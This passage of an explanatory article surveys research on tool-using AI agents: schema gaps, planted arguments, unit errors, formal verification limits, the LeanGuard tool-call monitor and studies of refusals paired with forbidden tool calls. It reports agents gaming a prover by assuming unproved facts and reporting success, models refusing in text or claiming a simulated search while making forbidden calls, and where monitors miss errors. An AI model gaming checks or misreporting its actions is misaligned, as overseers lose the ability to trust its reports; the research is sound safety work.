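Many schemas also leave out rules that a machine could check. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 15.2% of the parameters had a list of permitted values, a required format or a numeric range, and only 1.1% had a numeric range. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one constraint appeared only in the explanatory text, where a validator cannot enforce it.

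One service for finding people by job and employer expected a company size of 51 to 200 employees to be written as "51,200". A search in that format returned 28,417 people. When the size was written as "51-200", the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as a search with no company size. The service reported success each time, and both values satisfied the schema because it required only text.

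Li and colleagues then sent altered values to live services from 27 vendors. After excluding values that the services interpreted correctly, they found that all 111 values that broke a machine-readable constraint produced an error message. Of the 61 that broke a constraint written only in text, 44 failed silently. The researchers are all affiliated with Monid, the company whose software relayed the calls, and Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 errors. The result therefore mainly measures what a validator can do with a complete schema.

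Completing the schema also changed what models sent. Twelve models tried to fill in a "department" field whose description gave one example of a permitted value, and all 88 scored attempts failed. When the schema listed the permitted values, none of 89 attempts failed.

But a permitted value can still be the wrong one. A car search described its "condition" field as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When users asked for certified cars, all 23 calls sent "used" and got back a plausible list of the wrong cars. Adding the missing category fixed this. A complete list of permitted values would not help if the agent picked the wrong category from it.

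### An experiment with one wrong argument

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested what happens after a wrong value passes validation. The agents worked with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In half the runs, software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value. It might change London to Manchester, shift a date by 180 days, or substitute another patient, a related drug or a nonexistent calendar event. The agent then received the result of the altered call and continued the task.

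Gurram compared each altered run with a normal run of the same task by the same model, which gave 1,085 pairs across seven models. A program recalculated the correct results and checked the tools used, the arguments executed, any changes made and the values in the answer. The error rate rose from 52.4% in the normal runs to 74.5% in the altered runs. Of the 516 normal runs that were correct, 286 became wrong when the first call was altered. In another 47 pairs, the normal run was wrong and the altered run was correct, probably because a model does not always act the same way twice.

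| Model | Error rate, normal runs | Error rate, altered runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| o3-mini | 22.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.3% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.7% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% | 69.7% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 94.9% | 95.4% |

The small changes for the last two models don't show robustness, because Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was rarely a call to alter, and many of GPT-4o-mini's calls failed validation. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and none failed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the alteration, so the increase is not a clean estimate of the alteration's effect.

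In 157 of the 286 runs that became wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. The scoring program counts such a run as wrong regardless of the agent's answer, so part of the increase comes from the scoring rule. However, in 135 of those 157 runs, the answer also contained values that the correct call did not support. The other runs mostly ended with an incomplete task, a refusal or an invented result.

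Other checks on the same runs missed most of the added errors. A panel of three language models found an increase in errors of only 2.5 percentage points. The panel compared each answer with a stored reference, but the references described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") and did not contain the correct temperature. Gurram also tested a monitor that stopped a run at its second validation or tool error. That rule triggered on 3.2% of runs with a valid planted argument and on 3.5% of the same tasks without one, because a call for the wrong city runs normally. The monitor also rejected answers containing numbers that appeared in no tool result, but this rule does not catch a temperature copied from Manchester's forecast, which is a tool result.

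Gurram suggests comparing the executed arguments with the user's request. In a replay, this comparison separated altered runs from normal ones, partly because the experiment had replaced values that came from the request. A simple version would catch "Manchester" when the user wrote "London", but it would pass the rice order because "five" is in the request.

The experiment has several limits. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier. The prompts did not show the models the tools' schemas, which caused many malformed calls. In a rerun with schemas, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on normal tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Each condition had only one run per task. None of the planted errors was a wrong unit.

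The agents also had the advantage of having chosen the right value, so a forecast for another city should have looked odd. An agent that has itself mistaken cents for dollars may find nothing odd in the result. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) studied mistakes that Qwen3-8B made on its own in long tool-using tasks. As judged by another model, Qwen3-8B later corrected 18.74% of its faulty steps and fully recovered in 14.19% of the runs that contained an error.

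### How models lose track of a unit

Some models make unit errors even in school arithmetic. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) wrote 3,600 word problems and restated their quantities in equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, 25% and 0.25, or 2 meters and 200 centimeters. Five open-weight models answered 96.9% to 99.6% of the original problems correctly, but they answered every version correctly for only 84.8% to 98.1% of them.

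Mistral Small 4 had the weakest result. On the 1,000 problems that had a version in smaller units, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9%. Of its 301 errors, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. One problem asked for the total length in meters of 11 boards, each 330 centimeters long. The model correctly calculated 3,630 centimeters but then answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3. Atta-Duncan points out that a schema checking only the answer's form could accept this.

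This problem was mostly limited to Mistral and to two of the four problem types, which accounted for 253 of its 265 power-of-ten errors. The other four systems scored at least 97.1% on the converted versions. Mistral ran with its reasoning mode off.

Atta-Duncan's own answer checker made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers because it couldn't parse ordinary scientific notation such as 1.494 × 10⁴. On problems written that way, the model GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.7% before the checker was corrected and 98.8% afterward. A strict format check can therefore reject a correct value in an unfamiliar notation and accept one that is wrong by a factor of 100.

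Asking the same question in several notations and comparing the answers did not work well for detecting errors. In a smaller test, disagreement flagged 122 cases, only one of which was a real mistake. However, the models made hardly any errors on those problems, so there were few to detect.

A model can also carry a unit change made by someone else into its answer. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models partly solved arithmetic problems to finish, using 100 problems for each type of alteration. One type restated an intermediate result in another unit. For example, a problem asked how many minutes David would need to wash 64 windows, and the partial solution gave the time as 9,600 seconds. GPT-4o-mini worked out that this was 160 minutes, converted it back to seconds, and answered 9,600.

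These alterations lowered average accuracy from 94.8% to 86.2%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 97% to 77%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by only 2 points. Plain arithmetic errors lowered accuracy more on average, but some models corrected them, whereas unit errors "frequently cascade silently", according to Aravindan and Kejriwal. They also warn that many questions didn't name a unit for the answer. A correct answer in seconds may therefore be marked wrong, so the true effect is probably smaller than the measured one.

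Neither of these studies used tool calls, but both show that a number can become separated from its unit inside the model's working, before any validator receives the number.

### Units in types and field names

Software can track units separately from numbers with dimensional analysis, the method physicists use to check equations. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length or time, and each dimension has many units. Only quantities of the same dimension can be added or compared. Multiplying or dividing quantities also multiplies or divides their units.

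*OptArgus* (2026), which looks for errors in optimization programs written by language models, has an example from a data center's electricity bill. The cost for a period should be the price in yuan per kilowatt-hour, times the power in kilowatts, times the length of the period in hours. Suppose the price is 0.8 yuan, the servers draw 500 kilowatts and each period lasts 15 minutes:

0.8 yuan/kWh × 500 kW × 0.25 h = 100 yuan

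0.8 yuan/kWh × 500 kW = 400 yuan per hour

A program that leaves out the time still runs and returns a bill four times too large. If the periods lasted an hour, leaving out the time wouldn't change the number, so a test on hourly data would miss the error. The units would still be wrong, because yuan per hour is not an amount of money. Similarly, a checker that treated ether and dollars as different units could have rejected Moonwell's price for cbETH.

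Checking dimensions does not catch a mix-up between cents and dollars, because both are money. The software has to track the unit itself. *Osprey* (Jiang and Su, 2006) observes that standard type systems do not prevent unit errors, and presents a type system for C that treats units as types. According to tianpan.co, F# can refuse to compile a program that adds cents to dollars.

That protection ends at the tool call, which carries a plain number. The tool's designer has to put the unit back, either in the field's name ("amount_cents") or in a second required field that lists the permitted units. Li and colleagues did not test units, but their results suggest that models would use such a list, since only 3 of 395 calls contained a value outside the lists the researchers added.

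In the jacket example, labeling the unit on the refund tool alone would not have prevented the error, because the agent knew the tool's unit and misread the one in the order record. If the record had a field called "price_cents" and the tool had one called "amount_cents", the agent would only have to copy the number, though it could still get this wrong. For full refunds, a safer tool would take the order number and look up the price itself, so the agent would not enter an amount.

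### Checkers that infer units in existing code

Adding units to every variable in an old program takes a lot of work, so researchers have built static checkers, which infer the units by examining code without running it. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) describes one for robot software. Many robot programs use shared libraries whose data have known units, such as meters for a position. The checker tracks these units through the program's arithmetic and reports operations with inconsistent units.

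Ore and colleagues ran the unit checker on 213 open-source systems with more than 900,000 lines of code and found inconsistencies in 11% of them. Of its high-confidence reports, 87% were correct and the rest were false alarms. This figure does not measure how many errors the tool missed. It must have missed some, because *phys* (Kate, Ore and colleagues, 2018) reports that it could assign units to only a small fraction of the variables outside the shared libraries. Their newer checker also uses hints such as variable names, and combines them by probability. It reported about twice as many inconsistencies, and 85.3% of its reports were correct.

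One of their examples is a line of code that should calculate the distance to a point from its offsets x and y, in meters. The programmer typed a plus sign in place of a multiplication sign:

√(x × x + y + y) instead of √(x × x + y × y)

The code compiles, but if x is 3 and y is 4, it returns about 4.1 meters instead of 5. If y is 2, it returns the right answer, because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. A unit checker finds the error without test values, because the line adds square meters to meters.

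In 2022, *SA4U* reported that unit errors made up over 10% of bugs in drones' built-in software, and that over 30% of those errors caused crashes. Its checker infers units from simulated flights and from the definitions of the messages that drones exchange. The definitions help because a program can use its own units consistently and still send a number to another program that uses different ones, as happened with Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster data.

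These checkers can examine the code of an AI agent's tools and any programs the agent writes, but they cannot check the unit of a bare number that the model puts into a tool call, because there is no code from which to infer it.

### Errors in the right unit

If the agent refunds $400 for the $40 jacket, the unit is right but the number is wrong, so a unit checker won't catch the error. *Gecko* (2026) adds a language model that judges whether arguments fit their descriptions and fall within a reasonable range. That model could catch a clock hour of 45, but it would probably accept the refund, because it is instructed to accept an argument when in doubt and $400 is a reasonable price for a jacket.

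Checking units also doesn't catch a swap between two quantities measured in the same unit. Suppose a drone should fly to a point 300 meters east and 20 meters north, and the agent swaps the two numbers. Both values are still in meters, but the drone ends up about 396 meters from its target. *Detecting Argument-Swap Bugs Using Context-Enhanced Code Representations* (2026) presents a program that uses argument names and the surrounding code to look for swaps. The program often raises false alarms on pairs such as x and y or width and height, which look similar in either order, and it misses swaps when the names are generic, such as "a" and "b".

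Two positions can even have the same unit and label but be measured from different starting points. "Two meters ahead" means one place if a robot measures from its own body and another if it measures from the corner of the room. Kate, Chinn and colleagues (2021) extended unit types to these frames of reference. Like a unit checker, their checker can find these errors because it tracks an additional property of each number. It reported 190 inconsistencies in 180 robot projects, and 154 of those inconsistencies were real.

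For an ordinary wrong number, the check needs a value from outside the call. Suppose the customer should receive $40 for the jacket:

| Mistake | Type check | Unit check | Comparison with the jacket's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount is the word "forty" | Blocked | Not reached | Not reached |
| A program passes 40 dollars to a function that expects cents | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| The agent requests $400 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
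| The agent refunds $40 to another customer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

To stop the last refund, the monitor would also have to compare the customer in the call with the one who returned the jacket.

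## Formally verified software and guardrails: faults outside the specification

Formal verification means writing a proof, which a computer can check, that a program meets its specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not only the inputs somebody tested. According to *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), programmers have verified only a tiny fraction of all software, because the proofs take much more labor than the programs. AI agents can now write many of these proofs.

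A proof that a program meets its specification relies on assumptions about everything around the program, such as the network, the operating system and the proof checker. The program can still do harm if one of these assumptions is false, or if the specification leaves out something the program's users need.

### A proved refund rule that pays twice

Suppose the shop sends all its agent's refunds through a small function with this specification:

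amount of each refund ≤ price of the returned item

The function looks up the price, compares it with the requested amount, and pays only if the amount is no larger. The proof is short, because only one path through the function leads to a payment and that path starts with the comparison. The function would block the $4,000 refund for the $40 jacket.

Now the agent requests a correct $40 refund, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the agent tries again. The customer receives $80. Each payment satisfies the specification and the proof is still correct, but the rule limits single refunds and the error is in their total. To prevent it, the shop needs a different specification:

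refunds already paid on the item + new refund ≤ price of the item

The total starts at zero, and every payment that passes this comparison leaves it at or below the price. By induction, no series of refunds can exceed $40. This proof assumes the recorded total is up to date. If two requests arrive together and the function reads a total of zero for both, the customer again receives $80. The programmers must either prove this can't happen or make the function handle one request at a time.

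### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for errors that remain after formal verification. They studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers. The servers must stay consistent even when messages go missing, and IronFleet and Verdi are also designed to survive server crashes.

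The researchers read the code and documentation to find out what each system assumed, then tried to violate those assumptions. One of their programs duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and returned false system errors. They also checked whether bugs from one system, or from unverified systems, occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
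|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's servers did not have to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Interface with unverified code | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new data |

The IronFleet specification had the same gap as the refund rule. IronFleet's servers discarded duplicate requests, but the specification did not require them to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn the feature off, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency did not cover duplicate requests. They added a comment to the code to warn other programmers.

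The more alarming bug was in the build tool, which read the verifier's first message, reporting no errors, and stopped before the next one, reporting that the prover had crashed. IronFleet's own package contained incompatible libraries that caused this crash, so the tool could approve any program, including one that asserted something false.

Most of the interface bugs made servers crash or hang. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated old update could therefore overwrite a newer one.

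Fonseca and colleagues searched for bugs for more than eight months and found none in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Four mature unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year. The systems are too different to compare their bug counts directly, but the result is still impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. For a verified component to violate a property that somebody set out to prove, the code must have an error and the specification or the tools must have a matching one.

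### Bugs in software that AI agents wrote and verified

More recent cases follow the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a file compression program. Ten AI agents had built the program and proved it correct in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. That theorem would hold even if neither step changed the data, but lean-zip's other proofs cover parts of the compression format.

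The blogger removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then asked Claude to search for faults. Over about 19 hours, 16 testing programs ran the software more than 105 million times on altered inputs. They found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it.

One fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. The code accepted the file size an archive declared without checking it, so a 156-byte archive that declared several exabytes made it run out of memory. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the variable could hold, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and could write far past the end of them.

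The proof checker can also be wrong. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports a fix to Lean's kernel, the program that checks its proofs. Before the fix, a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. A separately written checker lacked this bug but had another, and the person who discovered the kernel bug showed that one proof could exploit both.

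An honest programmer is unlikely to write such a proof by accident, but AI agents sometimes look for ways around a check. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents that wrote and verified a large collection of security software. When one agent could not prove some of the required facts, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp prohibited the practice. The agent then excluded parts of the code from proof. Philipp couldn't ban that outright, because some code, such as network connection handling, has to stay outside the proof.

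The prover checked 49,280 conditions in Philipp's collection and all held, but one program still had a serious bug. It implemented SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, and computed its encryption keys from several values joined in a fixed order. The agent had swapped two of those values. For this program, the agents had proved only the absence of run-time errors such as numerical overflow, which did not depend on the order. When the program connected to another SSH program, the opening exchange worked but the first encrypted message failed. A test between two copies of the agent's program would probably have missed the bug, because both would have computed the same wrong keys.

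### What verification rules out

The proofs still have value despite these bugs. The documentation of seL4, a verified operating system core, lists classes of common errors that the proofs rule out, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. Attackers have exploited such errors for decades, and testing cannot show that none remain.

A proof also requires written assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the proof of confidentiality covers leaks through the kernel's storage but not through timing, where an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes. Engineers who know this can measure timing separately, as Philipp did for some of the encryption code. Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs in a few hundred lines of interface code and tools, a tiny part of what the systems relied on, so a reviewer with limited time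 can start there.

Verification also takes less human work now. Philipp estimates that the agents reduced it by a factor of 20 to 40, though this is based on a single comparison with a junior developer. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications, which agents now often write too.

### Whether AI-written specifications capture the intention

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models written programming tasks, each with a program meant to solve it, and asked them to write a specification for checking each program. In 903 cases the program was wrong, so a faithful specification should have made verification fail.

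Wang and colleagues classed each model's specifications as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. The true share may be higher for GPT-5.5, because 303 of its specifications could not be classified reliably. Across the three models, 185 of 2,709 attempts let a wrong program pass. The specification was too weak to exclude the error in 74 of those cases and copied the program's mistake in the other 111. A model that reads the faulty refund function might likewise copy its mistake by specifying that every request leads to a payment.

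A failed verification was also weak evidence that a program was wrong, because only 18% of attempts on correct programs passed. If half the programs were wrong, then at these rates about 27% of those that passed would be wrong, or 13% with GPT-5.5. The models ran with their reasoning modes off and might do better with them on.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software problems. Without verification, its fixes passed the hidden tests 85.0% of the time. When the model wrote its own specification and proved its code against it, the rate barely changed, ranging from 83.8% to 85.6% across three verification systems. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the rate rose to between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of this gain came from learning which code to change, but that information alone raised the rate only to 88.2%.

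In a separate test, Claude wrote only specifications, and 56% of them passed an audit by other language models. The specifications were mostly right about the functions they described, but their usual fault was leaving out other behavior that the fix required.

### How LeanGuard decides on a tool call

A guardrail for AI agents can also come with a proof. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks every tool call, before it runs, against a policy written in Lean.

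LeanGuard treats the agent's tool call as untrusted. Software called an adapter checks the arguments against the tool's schema, reads the current records from the shop's or airline's database, and works out the facts the policy needs, such as who owns an order. Text returned by a tool never counts as evidence, so an attacker can't authorize a payment by planting a note that the customer has approved it. The agent can use a real confirmation only once, for the exact action and arguments the customer saw, and only if the relevant records haven't changed.

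LeanGuard also records each approved call in a history before running it, so the operation counts as used even if the reply never arrives. With a rule that allows one refund per item, this would prevent the second payment for the jacket.

A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and LeanGuard allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- at least one permit covers the call
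- the call meets every requirement that applies
- no prohibition applies
- no rule produces an error

Missing data produces an error, which blocks the call. Rules can also refer to earlier events. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to read an order's status before changing the order.

### What Sankar and colleagues proved

Sankar and colleagues wrote a separate mathematical definition of what a policy's rules mean. They proved that LeanGuard's decision procedure agrees with this definition for every policy and every history. So if a policy requires confirmation before a refund, a programming error in that procedure can't let an unconfirmed refund through.

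The theorem would hold equally for a policy whose only rule was the limit on single refunds, so it does not show that a policy is good. A language model drafted the rules for the customer-service tests from written policies, and people corrected them, but the proofs can't detect a rule that both the model and the people missed. The rules also cover only what LeanGuard can enforce at a tool call.

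The guarantee also assumes that the adapter reports the records correctly and that every consequential call goes through the monitor. The proof does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of the customer's consent. LeanGuard is written in Lean, so it also depends on Lean's kernel and runtime.

### Benchmark results

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with and without LeanGuard. τ²-bench simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. DTap tests whether attackers can misuse an agent, either through direct instructions or through instructions hidden in data it reads. In the guarded runs below, LeanGuard told the agent which rule a blocked call had broken:

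| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench runs flagged by an AI judge | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| DTap direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Without a guard, the agents on τ²-bench made at least 33 calls that broke the Lean policy and changed records. With LeanGuard, they made none. LeanGuard runs only the calls its policy allows, so this result follows from the design and is not evidence that the policy is complete.

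The AI judge provides a better test because it compared the calls with the benchmark's full written policy. It flagged 88 guarded runs in which LeanGuard had approved every call. Some flags were mistakes. For instance, the judge flagged 18 activations of roaming service because it had no access to the record that the customer's line was abroad. In other runs, the Lean policy was incomplete. It did not limit the total mobile data an agent could add to a customer's account, the same kind of omission as in the refund rule. A few runs had faulty evidence, such as a recorded approval that left out the customer's payment limit.

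The DTap results overstate what LeanGuard can do in normal use. The agents had permission to read records but not to change them, so LeanGuard blocked many legitimate tasks along with the attacks. In the telephone company domain, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, LeanGuard reduced successful direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% without reducing the number of tasks completed. Across all the domains, 289 attacks still succeeded, although LeanGuard allowed no changes to the records during those attacks. The harm was in the text the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, which a monitor of tool calls does not check.

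### Testing a specification

*Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right. Programmers can still find many faults before asking the user.

One way to test a specification is to break the program deliberately and see whether verification fails. Ma and colleagues required each of their reference specifications to reject the original faulty code, and also checked whether verification caught small changes they made to the correct code. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disabled random parts of IronFleet. Depending on the function, the tool took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts to produce a version that accepted duplicate requests and still passed verification.

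This method works only if the program has the safeguard that the specification lacks. The first refund function has no protection against repeats, so there is nothing to disable. Its programmers could instead use a prover to check whether the specification permits an unwanted result, such as $80 in refunds for a $40 jacket. Fonseca and colleagues did this for a simple counter built on IronFleet. They proved that its specification allowed a single request to leave the counter at any value, because the servers could carry out the request repeatedly.

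Provers can also find specifications that no program could satisfy. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build verified software, had AI agents try to prove its specifications wrong. The agents found 38 defects in 9 of the benchmark's 43 released projects. In one project, one specification required a function to reject the equals sign and another required the function to accept it.

A specification can be consistent and still misstate the standard it is based on, so programmers also need examples from another source. One of Philipp's agents wrote an encryption routine that was right for the smallest version of an algorithm but wrong for the larger ones. The routine passed every proof, and the official test cases for the larger versions exposed the error. To check LeanGuard's telephone policy in a similar way, a tester could take the data limit from the company's written policy, request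 several small additions that together exceed it, and see whether LeanGuard blocks the last one.

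## Refusals in text and forbidden tool calls

LeanGuard checks an agent's tool calls and cannot detect harm in the text the agent writes. Many safety tests have the opposite limitation, because they score a model's text and ignore its tool calls. A model can write that it must not open a patient's record and still open it in the same turn.

Scoring text made sense for chatbots because a chatbot that declines to explain how to make a weapon has withheld the only help it could give. Developers therefore trained models on people's ratings of written answers, and testers counted refusals. An agent can also call tools, so its written refusal protects the patient only if it doesn't call the records tool. For agents, refusals became a proxy for not acting. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, cite a survey of 210 safety benchmarks. Most tested only text, and the survey found none that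 scored refusals and tool calls together.

### Refusing and acting in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models as workplace assistants in six settings. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The settings were pharmaceutical research, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each setting had four or five simulated tools and invented private data. In seven scenarios per setting, a user sought restricted data, for example by claiming an emergency, impersonating an official or simply asking. In two more, the user made a legitimate request.

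The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The neutral version told the model to use its tools to help. A safety version also told it to verify authorization before any call, and a tool-encouraging version told it to call the relevant tools first. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs.

A fixed program decided whether a call was forbidden. In most settings, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, because the tools' descriptions labeled their data as sensitive. In the pharmaceutical and infrastructure settings, the program also checked the call's arguments, so it could classify a query for patient records as forbidden but allow one for a summary of side effects. A forbidden call counted even if other software then blocked it. To detect refusals, a second program searched the model's final reply for phrases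 such as "I cannot".

Every run had one of four outcomes. These are the shares for two of the models with the tool-encouraging prompt, in the scenarios that sought restricted data:

| Forbidden call | Final reply | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | 16% | 74% |
| Yes | Refusal, no private data | 28% | 4% |
| Yes | Contains private data | 54% | 15% |
| Yes | No refusal, no private data | 2% | 7% |

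Cartagena and Teixeira call the second row the gap. It was smaller with the safety prompt, at between 1% and 7% of runs depending on the model, but it still occurred in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs. Almost half of those were in the legal setting, where talk of privilege and confidentiality readily prompted refusals.

### What a refusal tells a supervisor

The 28% figure is the share of all runs in which GPT-5.2 refused and made a forbidden call anyway. A supervisor who has just read a refusal needs a different number, the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call. The published rates allow a rough reconstruction of the counts:

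| GPT-5.2, tool-encouraging prompt | Forbidden call | No forbidden call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, no private data in reply | 211 | 55 | 266 |
| All other runs | about 424 | about 66 | about 490 |
| Total | about 635 | about 121 | about 756 |

The overall rate of runs with both a refusal in text and a forbidden call is 211 out of 756, or 28%. The conditional rate, among only the runs with a refusal, is 211 out of 266, or 79%. Since 635 of the 756 runs contained a forbidden call, the supervisor should put the chance of one at about 84% before reading the reply. Reading a refusal lowers that only to 79%, so the text is nearly useless for monitoring this model's actions.

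The overall rate can also be low merely because a model seldom refuses, and a model that never refused would have a rate of zero. With the same prompt, GLM-4.7's overall rate was only 8%, but it refused in only about 15% of runs, and 53% of its refusals came with a forbidden call. For Claude, 7% of refusals came with a forbidden call, so its refusals were much better evidence that it hadn't made one.

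These figures are harder to interpret because the final reply comes after the tool calls, so a model may have fetched the data, recognized the problem and refused to pass the data on. That is better than a leak, but Cartagena and Teixeira still count it as a violation because a real query takes effect as soon as it runs.

The count of forbidden calls also reflects how willing a model is to use tools at all. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The simulated tools returned everything without a login or permission check, so the figures describe what models attempt, not how much data a real company would lose.

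A check on tool calls does not depend on whether the model refuses in text. When the researchers turned on software that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from tool results, the share of runs that leaked private data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points with the neutral prompt. They detected no drop in how often the models attempted forbidden calls. In one blocked run, Claude recognized that the user was trying to manipulate it, then tried to read four passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether to allow the attempt. Such cases are one reason to build classifiers that ignore an agent's prose.

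### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of order by comparing separate runs. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched groups of three. One prompt in each group was for a plain chat, one gave the model tools, and one gave it tools and pressured it to comply. Twenty fixed rules identified unsafe calls, such as a trade without an approval ticket.

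They then took the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how often it made an unsafe call when it had tools. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment on the models' internal states.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after chat refusal, ordinary prompt | Same, with pressure | Unsafe calls removed by restoring the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
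| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 34% |

Qwen would rank among the safest of the five models in a chat test, yet it had the largest gap. Command R's small gap is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests with the ordinary prompt, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

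Some runs contained both a refusal and an unsafe call. In one, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a search for a privileged legal file and would not run the search. The log shows that Gemma had made the call, with the option to include privileged material switched on.

Adding tools also changed the wording of the prompts, which often named the tool to use. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated these factors in eight open-weight models. Instructions to behave like an agent made little difference without tools. Showing the models tools reduced refusals in all eight, even when the prompt asked for an answer in prose. Telling the models to act reduced refusals further. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of harmful requests in chat and 10% when told to act.

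### Why restoring the refusal signal changed little

A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful chat requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction in the space of activations. They measure how far a new request's activations lie along this direction and treat that number as the strength of the refusal signal.

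Just before the models began to respond, this signal was weaker with tools present in four of the five models and did not change significantly in the fifth, Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.86, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it to its value for the matching chat request. As the table shows, this removed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. It removed 90% in Gemma, but almost entirely because Gemma stopped calling tools. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model calls a tool more than whether the call is safe.

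The effect may have been weak partly because the researchers changed a single number in one layer, while refusal may depend on several directions, layers or positions in the text. Their direction was also an imperfect measure of refusal, because they derived it from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction made the models refuse more often in chat, although removing a refusal signal should make them refuse less often.

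The experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues suggest another explanation. Their models still had information about a request's harmfulness when they used tools, and a measure built from chat activations still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well. But at the same measured level of harm, the models refused less readily with tools than in chat. If Gupta's models behave similarly, restoring the signal to its chat level would not be enough, because a model with tools needs a stronger signal before it refuses.

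In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal further, enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls, also removed 87% to 90% of the harmless ones.

### Training on refusals

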